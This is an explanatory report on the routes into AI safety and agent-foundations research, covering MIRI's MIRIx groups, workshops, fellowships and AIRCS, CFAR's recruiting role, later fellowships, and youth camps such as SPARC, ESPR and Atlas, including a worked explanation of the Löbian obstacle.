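On the other hand, Garrabrant was already posting on LessWrong about related mathematics, and MIRI might well have noticed him there. The meetup's clearest contribution was giving him a collaborator, Demski, who knew the problem and already had a link to MIRI. Garrabrant called this very lucky, and he was probably right, since few cities had anyone like Demski. The meetup mattered less as a way in for Demski, because he had attended a MIRI workshop before the two began working together.

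### How MIRIx worked

On 29 May 2014, about a month after the Los Angeles workshop, MIRI offered to pay for similar events elsewhere. Mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could apply to have their expenses reimbursed. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to a group's first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions, or arranged for one to join by Skype.

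The program grew quickly at first. MIRI's *2014 review* (March 2015) counted 14 active groups and about 85 people who had attended at least one workshop. It called MIRIx a "key component" of MIRI's system for finding and developing researchers. MIRI was inviting promising members to its summer workshops and had started paying especially productive ones to do part-time research from home. It had also contracted one participant, James Cook, to help run the program. In 2015 MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events.

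These figures measure activity, and MIRI published no count of the members who later found jobs in AI safety. Some attendees were also not newcomers. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted a MIRIx workshop at Oxford to develop a technical research agenda, and attendees included Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano, who had been at MIRI's first research workshop in 2012. An event like that could produce useful research ideas, but it recruited few people, if any.

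In March 2019 MIRI released the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which advised MIRIx groups, based on MIRI's experience of why research groups succeed or fail. In it, MIRI asks readers to imagine moving a solid iron cube one metre across. About 150 people would be strong enough to lift it, but only around ten can stand close enough to grip it. MIRI hoped that local groups would give more people a way to work on the alignment problem. It wanted the groups to do original research as well as read other people's work, and it did not want to become the authority on how they should think about the problem.

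The guide's announcement suggests the groups could be fragile. Seattle's was small and restarting, Vancouver's was looking for more people, and one organizer was just starting a group at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine is not on MIRI's final list of 15 groups in ten countries, from Fort Collins, Colorado, to Kagoshima, Japan. Most listed groups had a single contact person, so a group could easily lapse when its organizer moved away or lost interest.

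MIRI had discontinued the program by 2024. In its notice, MIRI thanked past organizers and participants but did not give a reason. By then it had moved away from the mathematics the groups were meant to study, and people could find similar meetings elsewhere. For example, AI Safety at UCLA, a university group, ran a weekend workshop on theoretical alignment for fewer than 15 people.

### Evidence from other cities and the 2020 survey

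There is very little evidence on whether rationalist meetups led people into AI safety, and most of it is anecdotal. Even people who credit the rationalist community often don't say which part of it influenced them. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* that she got involved in the community during graduate school and became convinced there that AI safety was important, which also led her to co-found the institute. She doesn't mention a local group, though one may have played a part.

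Kosoy's career shows that a local group was not necessary. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes reading MIRI's work and LessWrong, posting original ideas on the forum, being invited to workshops and eventually being paid by MIRI. Kosoy was also a contact for a MIRIx group and gave the introductory talk in Israel, but does not credit a local group in the interview with any of the steps towards paid research.

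The best figures on local groups are for effective altruism groups and come from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. Of its 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with such a group, and together they mentioned 66 groups. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, compared the groups using impact points. A group earned one point for each respondent it had slightly helped to do good, three for each it had helped, and ten for each it had helped a lot. It lost points for hindering people. Rose also calculated a version that gave more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy expected to do the most good.

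University groups received about 65 to 75% of the points given to all groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55%, more than all the non-university groups combined. Part of their lead may come from having existed for much longer than some groups at other leading universities.

The remaining 25 to 35% belongs to EA groups outside universities, such as EA London, and to a few groups on particular topics. Rose left LessWrong and Slate Star Codex meetups out of this analysis, although the survey had asked about them separately. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each of its measures. Local EA groups did well on nearly all of them, while rationalist meetups made neither of its two lists of top performers. Every influence in the survey received some points, so the meetups helped somebody, but the published results do not show how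 much.

The survey gives some reason to expect less from city meetups than from university groups. University groups can reach students while they are still choosing careers, whereas city meetups draw people of all ages, many of whom already have jobs they intend to keep. This reasoning is plausible, but the survey's finding is about EA groups, which encourage people to think about how to do good with their careers. Many rationalist meetups exist mainly for conversation, so the finding may not apply to them.

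The survey could also have missed some of what rationalist meetups did. Rose thought most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, after Garrabrant and Demski met. On the one measure that allowed the comparison, respondents gave about 30% of the credit to direct contact with particular people and only about 10% to meetup groups and other places for discussion. Someone in Garrabrant's position might well have named Demski and left out the meetup where they met. Several respondents also said that founding or running an EA group was an important part of how the group influenced them. The same may have been true in Los Angeles, where Garrabrant and Demski had no research group to join and had to start one.

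## How did MIRI's workshops and fellowships bring people into agent foundations?

Between 2012 and 2020, MIRI held research workshops and, with CFAR, a summer fellowship and a series of short workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Garrabrant and Demski did much of their early work on MIRI's problems in Los Angeles, but several other researchers MIRI hired in those years first worked with its staff at events in Berkeley.

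### The problem of trusting a successor

A newcomer at an early workshop would probably have met this problem. A program controls a dam and acts only when it has proved from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe. It can now install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Can the program prove that installing the successor is safe?

The program can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will act only when it has a proof of safety. It must then infer that those actions really will be safe. People make this inference without noticing it, but the program can make it only if its axioms let it infer, in general, that whatever they prove is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can do this.

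Let T be the system and φ any statement. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. If T trusted all its own proofs, it would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and therefore that 0 = 1. It could then prove any statement, including that opening every gate of the dam is safe.

Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013), a guide to a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, sets out the proof, which relies on the self-referential sentence L, "if T proves L, then φ".

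1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with what L says, this gives a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining the two statements gives "if T proves L, then φ".
3. That statement is L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check this proof too, so it proves that it proves L. By step 2, it proves φ.

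MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. The program cannot avoid it by predicting everything its successor will do, because a successor it could predict that well would hardly be smarter than the program itself.

One fix is to give the successor weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent, but each generation would then have to be weaker than the last, and the chain would eventually end. Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician then at Bristol, tried adding an unknown number k to the system. As long as k is above zero, the program may trust its successor's proofs, but it must lower k by one in whatever it concludes from them. The system stays consistent however large k is, so the trust can last for any number of generations, although no program in the chain can determine how many are left. Soares considered this a technical victory, but he did not think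 a real agent should reason this way, partly because it was unclear what k would mean to the agent.

Participants working on such problems had to distinguish between a statement being true, a system proving it, and the system proving that it can prove it. They also had to find out why attractive repairs fail. They did not need to know machine learning. Patrick LaVictoire wrote *An Introduction to Löb’s Theorem in MIRI Research* for new researchers after a talk at a MIRIx workshop. In the introduction, which MIRI (2015) published with the announcement, he writes that the theorem shows the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

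A contributor to LessWrong's page on *Löb's Theorem* recalls that the obstacle was a major focus at MIRI, and a common prerequisite in study guides, from about 2011 to 2016. The contributor thinks it mattered much less after Garrabrant's work on logical induction. But Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) still listed it as an open problem, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposed two new logics that avoid it.

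### The research workshops

MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano from UC Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. They spent a week on one approach to the Löbian obstacle. Twelve people attended the second workshop, which ran for three weeks in April 2013. They improved Fallenstein's method and wrote a paper on how programs could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other. MIRI held four more workshops that year, each about a week long, with 8 to 13 participants.

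Participants in MIRI's workshops came by invitation or application and worked together on open problems. In the summer of 2015, MIRI made it easier for newcomers to take part by holding six three-day introductory workshops. Each covered one topic from its research agenda, such as decision theory, and participants started projects that some of them continued afterwards. A weekend workshop in March 2017 was for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked much with MIRI. Not everyone who visited came for agent foundations, since MIRI also held four workshops for machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2017, the last partly funded by the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*.

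Soares went from visitor to director unusually quickly. He worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses while he was a programmer at Google, and he posted his guide to the Löbian obstacle the day before his first workshop began in December 2013. Three months later, MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired him because he had shown at the workshop that he could contribute in several ways, including as a writer. It hired Fallenstein at the same time, after she had attended four workshops. Soares recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* (2015) that he wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so, before he became director.

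MIRI's attendance lists give each participant's affiliation at the time, which makes it possible to follow some people to later posts.

| Person | First workshop listed | Affiliation then | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2012 | UC Berkeley | OpenAI by 2017; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | MIRI researcher, 2015 to 2017 |
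| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | MIRI researcher until 2024 |
| Jan Leike | November 2013 | University of Freiburg | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team until 2024 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | MIRI's executive director from 2015 |
| Evan Hubinger | July 2018 | MIRI research intern | Researcher at Anthropic |

Counting everyone at a given workshop is fairer than using a table of successful people, which makes the workshops look more effective than they were. Of the 11 people besides Yudkowsky at the April 2013 workshop, four later appear on the lists as MIRI staff: Critch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Taylor. MIRI also announced in its *September 2015 Newsletter* that it was hiring a fifth, Bárász. Of the 12 at the December 2013 workshop, only Soares and Fallenstein later appear as staff. That workshop included established academics, such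 as the mathematician John Baez, who had less reason to change jobs.

Even these counts are weak evidence of the workshops' effect, because MIRI chose people who, like Demski, already had the right skills and some interest in the problems. The lists also leave out the applicants MIRI turned down.

Not everyone who stayed in AI safety stayed in agent foundations. Christiano came to at least seven of these events, but his own research was quite different from MIRI's, and in November 2017 MIRI held a workshop on how the two agendas related. Leike went on to work on aligning large AI models at a company. Both may have benefited more from meeting other people who took alignment seriously at MIRI's workshops than from the training in logic.

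### The summer fellowship

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program gave people more time to learn before they had to contribute. CFAR ran the first one for MIRI over three weeks in July 2015. The idea was last-minute, and the organizers said they would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. Applicants were interviewed about their mathematical ability and knowledge, but there were no formal prerequisites. Invited participants attended free, and those in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. The organizers said they could not have planned the program a year earlier, because far fewer people in mathematics were interested in AI risk then.

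The 2016 program had 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes a 16-day schedule that began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda. The participants then did research together for three days. The last three days included forecasting practice and private conversations with MIRI's researchers. Research took up less time than CFAR's material, which suggests that the organizers thought good reasoning habits were part of what a new researcher needed.

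By then MIRI had found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the 2015 program. If that program was about the same size as the next one, roughly a fifth of its participants went on to do research for MIRI, which is a high proportion for a summer school. But the full-time researcher was presumably Garrabrant, who was already a MIRI contractor when he attended.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

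AIRCS was shorter and aimed at a different group. CFAR had tried something similar in September 2016, when it used a Future of Life Institute grant to add a day on alignment to an ordinary workshop for people in machine learning. From February 2018, CFAR and MIRI staff ran AIRCS together in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. Participants heard talks on forecasting AI and where the technical problems might lie, and learned techniques for thinking about them. They also had long breaks for conversation and walks.

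The announcement of the 2019 fellowship compared the two programs for people unsure which to apply for. This table uses its figures, with additions from the organizers' other descriptions.

| | Summer fellowship | AIRCS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two weeks in 2019 | Four or five days |
| How often | Once a year | About every two months, or nine times a year by another organizer's count |
| Size | 14 people in 2016 | About 15 |
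| Main emphasis | Mathematics | Computer science |
| Intended participants | People interested in problems from *Embedded Agency* | Programmers and computer scientists curious about AI risk |
| Selection | Application and interview | Application and conversation; MIRI also sent job candidates |
| Costs covered | Food and lodging | Food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world |

MIRI recruited AIRCS participants largely from communities whose way of thinking it believed suited the problems, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematical logic. Edward Kmett, who was well known among them and worked with MIRI, attended eight to ten of the workshops. He said he wanted to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked with his colleagues, so he would not give them a wrong impression of MIRI.

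The two programs also recruited for different work. Between 2017 and 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into new research directions that required a lot of engineering, so it needed programmers. It still used the 2019 fellowship to look for people who might work on agent foundations. Someone who went from AIRCS to a job at MIRI could easily have ended up writing code for an unpublished project instead of working on the Löbian obstacle.

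### CFAR's role in finding researchers

CFAR presented itself as a place to learn to think better, but some of its work was recruitment for MIRI. In an October 2021 online discussion, someone guessed that CFAR was 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Anna Salamon, a CFAR co-founder, replied that this had been true for the previous few years but no longer was.

According to a former staff member's more detailed account, most of CFAR's effort and teaching between 2015 and 2018 was not aimed at bringing people into MIRI. CFAR did run the summer fellowship for that purpose, and its staff looked out for promising people at ordinary workshops. From 2018, AIRCS took up more and more of CFAR's time and became one of its two or three most important activities. MIRI paid AIRCS's direct expenses and lent it researchers.

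The two accounts are consistent if Salamon meant roughly 2018 to 2020. The 60% was one person's guess, not a measurement of how CFAR spent its time or money. But both people who gave these accounts knew CFAR well, and both described recruitment as having become a central part of its work. Someone who signed up for a general CFAR workshop in 2016 might reasonably not have known that the staff were also looking for future MIRI researchers.

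### A job candidate at an AIRCS workshop

The most detailed criticism of AIRCS came from a French computer scientist who had discovered MIRI through HPMOR and the Sequences. They applied for a job there in 2019, after Yudkowsky shared a post by Buck Shlegeris, then a MIRI recruiter, urging software engineers in effective altruism to apply. After an online quiz and two one-hour calls, MIRI gave the candidate a well-paid two-day programming task, then invited them to an AIRCS workshop before deciding.

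The workshop asked participants to be open about themselves, which was difficult because the staff who taught the sessions might later give an opinion on whether to hire them. Participants practised CFAR's techniques on real personal problems, and one of this candidate's biggest problems was not having a job. They also took part in "circling", a group exercise in noticing what one feels and putting it into words. The feedback form was awkward too, because it asked the candidate to comment on what was in effect a job interview before they had the result. A MIRI employee told the candidate to treat the workshop as a chance to socialize. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told the candidate that MIRI would not go ahead.

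Shlegeris publicly disputed some of the quotations and said that being as honest as possible was a poor description of circling. But he confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had suspected the candidate did not know enough about AI safety, but thought it worth inviting them anyway. He agreed the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Salamon added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI and she hoped participants would go into many kinds of AI safety work.

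The candidate accepted that they had misremembered some conversations, and said they had enjoyed much of the workshop. Their main complaint still stands, because nobody disputed the facts behind it. An employer can learn a lot about someone in four days of conversation, but a candidate cannot speak freely about their worries to people deciding whether to hire them. MIRI could have sent candidates to a separate event, or made its decision before inviting them.

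### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes why she joined MIRI and what her research there was like. When she finished her master's degree at Stanford, she had offers from MIRI and from Google, where she would have done machine-learning research. She chose MIRI, although it paid less, because she thought alignment was more important than anything she would do at Google and liked the idea of working with ambitious people who took the Sequences seriously. She enjoyed the research and did some of her best work there, including her part in logical induction.

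Taylor writes that the atmosphere changed in 2017, as people at MIRI and CFAR came to expect human-level AI sooner. MIRI became secretive and told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when such AI would arrive, because they thought discussing it could bring the danger closer. Her work, friendships and efforts at self-improvement all involved the same small community, so she had little distance from any of this. She came to fear she might do enormous harm by writing or even thinking the wrong things. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which also involved psychedelic drugs, and spent time in hospital. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had been hospitalized for psychiatric reasons.

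Soares replied that he had valued Taylor's research and thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misunderstood him in places. For example, she had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan to prevent disaster. He said he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had offered the plan only as his best concrete idea. A psychiatrist who joined the discussion blamed most of the crises on a separate circle that was hostile to MIRI and CFAR and encouraged drug use, but admitted having no hard evidence for all of this.

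No one can tell from these accounts how much MIRI's working conditions contributed to anyone's illness. Taylor herself said the cases were hard to attribute to the organizations, since some of the people had never worked for either. But critics were not the only people concerned about the programs' effects. Salamon wrote that the summer fellowship had produced some excellent research staff and also most of CFAR's least stable people. She thought spending weeks in workshops could be bad for people because they had no ordinary life in which to test what they had changed about themselves. CFAR planned to try several shorter workshops instead.

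Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a doctorate. But her account shows that people drawn to MIRI by a sense of mission could find the pressure hard to resist because they believed the future might depend on their work.

### How these routes closed

The pandemic stopped the AIRCS workshops in early 2020. The main reason they never came back, as a CFAR staff member explained in 2021, was that MIRI had ended the research programs it had been hiring for and so no longer had the same reason to pay for them.

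In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), a Russian programmer recalls applying in February 2020. Shlegeris rejected her after an online test but gave her a list of tasks that might change his mind. After she completed one, he told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would contact her when it resumed, but she never heard back. She suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers. A former employee replied that MIRI kept records of its applicants but had no system for checking whether it had forgotten any. By the time she wrote the post, she had got into AI safety through MATS.

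Agent foundations lost its main employer in 2024. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, its new priority was public communication and policy change. That June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected this kind of research to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had first considered changing the team's focus or helping it become an independent group.

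The decision affected experienced researchers as well as newcomers. Demski had been out of work for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had spent much of the year discussing the team's future at MIRI, and then applying for grants and jobs. If someone with his record had trouble finding money for this research, a beginner could expect more difficulty.

### Entering agent foundations since MIRI's change of direction

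Newcomers now have to look for individual researchers and small groups. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski invited others to work with him on tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can trust successors like itself. Several former MIRI researchers also sought money through a new network called AFFINE, but it received only small grants, and most of the researchers kept applying for funding separately.

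The Dovetail fellowship, which Alex Altair started in late 2024, pays newcomers to work under a mentor. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) says that 14 people applied for the first round. Altair interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow had already worked with Altair at AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams try out research projects, and did not have to apply. The fellows earned $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. By mid-February 2025 they had worked about 1,000 hours in total.

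The applicants fell into two fairly distinct groups, those who already belonged to the LessWrong and agent foundations community and those who seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. Altair turned some people down because they knew too little mathematics or were not really interested in the subject. Others already knew too much for Altair to help them. Fourteen applications are too few for any general claim, but they suggest that LessWrong was still an important source of people who specifically wanted to do this research.

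The fellowship also shows why agent foundations is hard to enter through a short program. Altair found that new people needed about three months just to learn the background, which was the fellowship's full planned length. In that time the fellows wrote four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Someone trying to prove a theorem may have nothing to show a future employer or funder after three months, whereas a fellow who trains a small AI model can often run an experiment and write it up in that time, even if the result is disappointing. Altair extended the fellowship by four months to allow more time for research, and hoped eventually to raise enough money to employ people for at least a year.

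## What do SPARC, ESPR and other youth programs do, and where do their alumni go?

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) and the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) are free residential camps that teach gifted students reasoning techniques, along with some mathematics and AI. Most of the students are still at school, several years younger than the people at MIRI's workshops, who could already do advanced mathematics or write software.

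SPARC came out of the same small circle as CFAR and MIRI. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) lists its founders as Andrew Critch and Anna Salamon of CFAR, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Yan Zhang. Zhang, a mathematician, still directs SPARC. In *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, a former student wrote that people around CFAR had started the camp to interest mathematics students in alignment and effective altruism, and that its focus had since widened.

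ESPR was called EuroSPARC until 2017. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, a new organization in Czechia took over the program in 2019. That organization now runs several camps under the name FABRIC.

### What happens at the camps

Both camps used to last two weeks. By 2026 they had become shorter, and they were about the same size.

| | SPARC | ESPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 dates | 22 July to 1 August | 26 July to 5 August |
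| Place | California State University, East Bay | A 16th-century country house in Somerset, England |
| Size | About 30 students | About 30 students and a dozen staff |
| Who can apply | High-school students and first-year undergraduates, usually from 11th grade up | Students aged 16 to 19 |
| Countries | Any | Any |
| Cost to students | Free | Free, with scholarships for travel |

SPARC does not ask for grades, test scores or recommendation letters. Applicants submit a written application and sometimes have a short interview, according to Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing for prospective students. Davey wrote in 2018 that most students had nonetheless won mathematics or computing olympiads, and Manifund mentions three students in one recent group who had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

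The first class in ESPR's example day is on Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief when new information arrives. Students apply it to medical tests. If one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill, because healthy people who get a false positive far outnumber the sick. The next class is about what stops talented people from pursuing ambitious goals. Another covers persuasion that works without good reasons, such as a car salesman's claim that an offer ends today.

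In the afternoon, students go for a walk to look for things they cannot explain, then take a class on misleading statistics. They also run their own sessions, which might cover frisbee, the game of Go or Löb's theorem. The day ends with short talks, stargazing and more mathematics at midnight.

SPARC's days are similar. SPARC's *Student life* lists three morning seminars, with classes of six to eight students, followed by electives, activities and an evening speaker. In 2017 SPARC made half its classes optional, and students still filled them. Its founders had concluded that conversations after class often influenced students more than the class did, so they set aside time for one-to-one talks. ESPR's alumni likewise tend to say that the other participants and the atmosphere mattered more than the classes. A timetable is therefore a poor guide to what students learn about AI risk, since they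 may hear most of it from instructors outside class.

### How much of the teaching concerns AI

In 2016 and 2017, SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and threats to human survival. Steinhardt taught machine learning and TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught optimization.

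The 2026 camp also included AI safety in its program. Manifund lists "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among the subjects, along with estimation and causal inference. It says the AI safety teachers have worked at MATS or BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses. Other staff work for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and for the trading firm Hudson River Trading.

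The 2026 curriculum on ESPR's home page includes AI evaluation alongside game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, argumentation and cognitive science. None of the classes in the camp's example day is about AI. The camp's current teaching is hard to reconcile with Davey's description of it as "explicitly focused on AI risk". Students who mainly want AI can apply to a separate FABRIC camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR).

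### What the funders hoped for

Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 in May 2016, with $137,000 for that year and $167,000 for the next. The camp's budget in 2015 had been about $90,000. Open Philanthropy expected the camp to "expand the horizons of some students with extremely high potential" and hoped they would go on to do more good. It was especially interested in whether they would become more aware of effective altruism and the problems effective altruists worry about, including risks from advanced AI. That awareness might lead some of the most mathematically able young people in the United States towards causes Open Philanthropy was likely to fund.

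The grant covered half the salary of a logistics manager, along with alumni events and a cash reserve. Salamon was the only one of the five organizers who was paid, and Open Philanthropy thought Christiano and Steinhardt could make better use of the time they were spending on logistics. Its main worry was that the manager would work for CFAR, because it had doubts about how well CFAR managed people.

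The Future of Life Institute was also giving SPARC about $30,000 a year. SPARC was more direct about careers in its proposal for that grant, promising to teach students how to choose a path with a large positive impact, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration", and to hold two classes on AI's effects on society.

Open Philanthropy later gave ESPR $340,000 over two years for a workshop of about 40 students a year. If the grant had covered every cost, the workshop would have cost $4,250 per student. Open Philanthropy expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", without naming AI. By July 2022, its support for ESPR had reached $510,000, according to the EA Forum, and that year it gave SPARC another $700,000 over two years.

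The camps now rely on other donors. ESPR says a grant from Carina Initiatives keeps it free to attend. SPARC, which costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run, reported receiving $120,000 from quantitative trading firms and said it would rather not have them as its only sponsors. That concern is sensible because SPARC hopes to widen its students' ambitions, while the firms presumably hope to meet future employees. They hire the same kind of mathematician that AI safety organizations want. A former Jane Street trader teaches SPARC's class on markets.

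### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship tried to do something similar with much more money. In 2022 its founders offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer program. They argued in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that much of the world's talent was stuck in high school, where students were sending "costly signals of academic ability" to universities when they could be working on important problems. They also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student they later accepted. One reader objected that this would encourage exaggerated references, but the nominations played no part in admissions.

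Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million in March 2022, classing the grant as part of its work to expand the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. It added $1.8 million that December and $2 million later, for a total of $8.8 million. The EA Forum page *Atlas Fellowship* records another $5 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

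The application began with a logic puzzle. Aisha is studying Brett's genes, Brett is studying Carmen's, and Carmen is studying Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone with the gene studying someone without it? The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, she is studying Darius, who lacks it, and if she doesn't, Brett is studying her. In later stages, applicants spent two to five hours writing about questions such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music, and then had at least one video interview.

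Atlas ran five 11-day programs in 2022. Its website reports 111 fellows from 18 countries, but the tax filings summarized in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* report 106 students. The filings list four programs in Berkeley and one in the UK.

Some people close to Atlas thought it was wasteful. In February 2023, a SPARC alum whom Atlas had turned down estimated that it spent $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, and asked why it needed such large scholarships when SPARC and ESPR attracted able students without paying them. Many fellows' parents could already afford university. One fellow in that position replied that the award let them consider a gap year working abroad, which their parents probably wouldn't have paid for. The scholarship for the 2023 program was $10,000.

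Atlas announced in November 2023 that it would close. In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas Vollmer gave three reasons. Funders were no longer likely to support taking hundreds of students a year, as he had wanted. The program had helped fellows pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. And he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The clearest examples of people Atlas sent towards AI safety are therefore its own staff.

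### FABRIC's later camps

FABRIC has expanded more cheaply, by running more camps of about the same size as ESPR. The team ran one of them, ASPR, outside Europe. FABRIC runs another, WARP, jointly with SPARC, alternating between Europe and the United States. PAIR had its third year in 2026, according to FABRIC, and takes people aged 16 to 21. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* describes PAIR's subject as how current AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind, and how the two relate.

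Some of the organizers have close ties to alignment research. Jan Kulveit leads a group in Prague that studies alignment and was previously at the Future of Humanity Institute. Longterm Wiki's *ASPR Team* lists nine people on the 2025 team, and Kulveit is the only one whose biography describes him as leading such research. The others include a family therapist, a game designer and a mathematician. Students at these camps can therefore meet someone who works on alignment, but they also meet adults with quite different careers.

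### Where alumni go

Neither SPARC nor ESPR has published a follow-up study of its students' careers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found SPARC's impact hard to assess because the program was young and its students were still in high school. SPARC has now run for well over a decade, so its earliest students are around 30, but its public claims about them remain general, such as that they include "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies".

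ESPR's organizers count almost 400 alumni across their camps. The great majority are at university or younger, and their pursuits include composing music, founding companies, researching AI and writing science fiction. This range fits the camp's stated aim of helping students understand themselves and the world, but it doesn't show how many alumni work on AI safety.

Neel Nanda is the best-documented case of an alumnus who went into AI safety. He already knew LessWrong when he went to ESPR, and he still expected to go into finance afterwards, so the camp may have strengthened an interest he already had. A 2022 Atlas fellow credited the program with inspiring them to help draft a proposal for an international agency to verify AI. That is closer to a direct effect, although a single project at about 18 doesn't show that the fellow went on to a career in the field.

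Davey's 2018 examples of alumni who went elsewhere were a group "oriented" towards AI who had founded AlphaSheets, a spreadsheet company for finance, and some students running a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. Another alum, Ofer Grossman, came back to work on the camp.

It is also unclear how many alumni joined AI companies, or how many of those work on making AI systems safer and how many on making them more capable. The teaching could naturally lead to either. A student could learn TensorFlow from Steinhardt, hear about AI risk from Christiano and meet a speaker from OpenAI in the same two weeks. If the camps made some students more interested in building powerful AI without making them more careful, a count of alumni in safety jobs would not show that effect.

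Around 2021, effective altruists argued online about the camps' results. One skeptic couldn't think of anyone in the UK or the EU who had attended SPARC, EuroSPARC or another school program and now worked full-time on effective altruist causes, and suggested that fewer than 1% of participants did. Others replied that at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute had attended one of these programs, and that most of the first EuroSPARC students were too young to have finished studying. Someone who had reviewed similar programs was excited by the career paths of about a third of participants, but admitted having had an incentive to be optimistic.

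These estimates differ so much partly because one is based on the jobs alumni hold and the other on how promising they seem. Even a low rate could matter in a small field. If SPARC has taught about 30 students every summer since 2012, the two organizations together have more than 800 alumni, and 1% of them would be about eight people. A single researcher as productive as Nanda might justify several years of SPARC's budget, provided that person would not have become one without the camp. Nobody has measured whether the camp has that effect.

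### The best age to hear about AI risk

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey offers some evidence on whether school is the right time to reach people. The median respondent was 20 at first exposure, and 27% were 18 or younger. When asked what the best age would have been, respondents gave an average and median answer of about 16.

Rose got that figure by converting free-text answers into numbers. Six people wrote something like "the earlier the better", which Rose entered as 12, and three said age 0. Leaving out the vague answers raises the median only to 16.5. Many respondents said they would have chosen a different subject at university, or wished they had done their soul-searching before they arrived. Only five people wished they had heard later than they did, by two to four years, and three of them had first heard at 18 or younger.

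However, Rose surveyed people whom Open Philanthropy's advisers had already noticed, so the answers come from people who stayed. Suppose 100 people hear about AI risk at 16 and 10 stay interested, while another 100 hear about it at 20 and 20 stay interested. A survey of the 30 who stayed might find that they all prefer hearing about it at 16. Reaching people at 20 would still have worked twice as well, but the survey wouldn't show this because it would leave out the 170 who lost interest.

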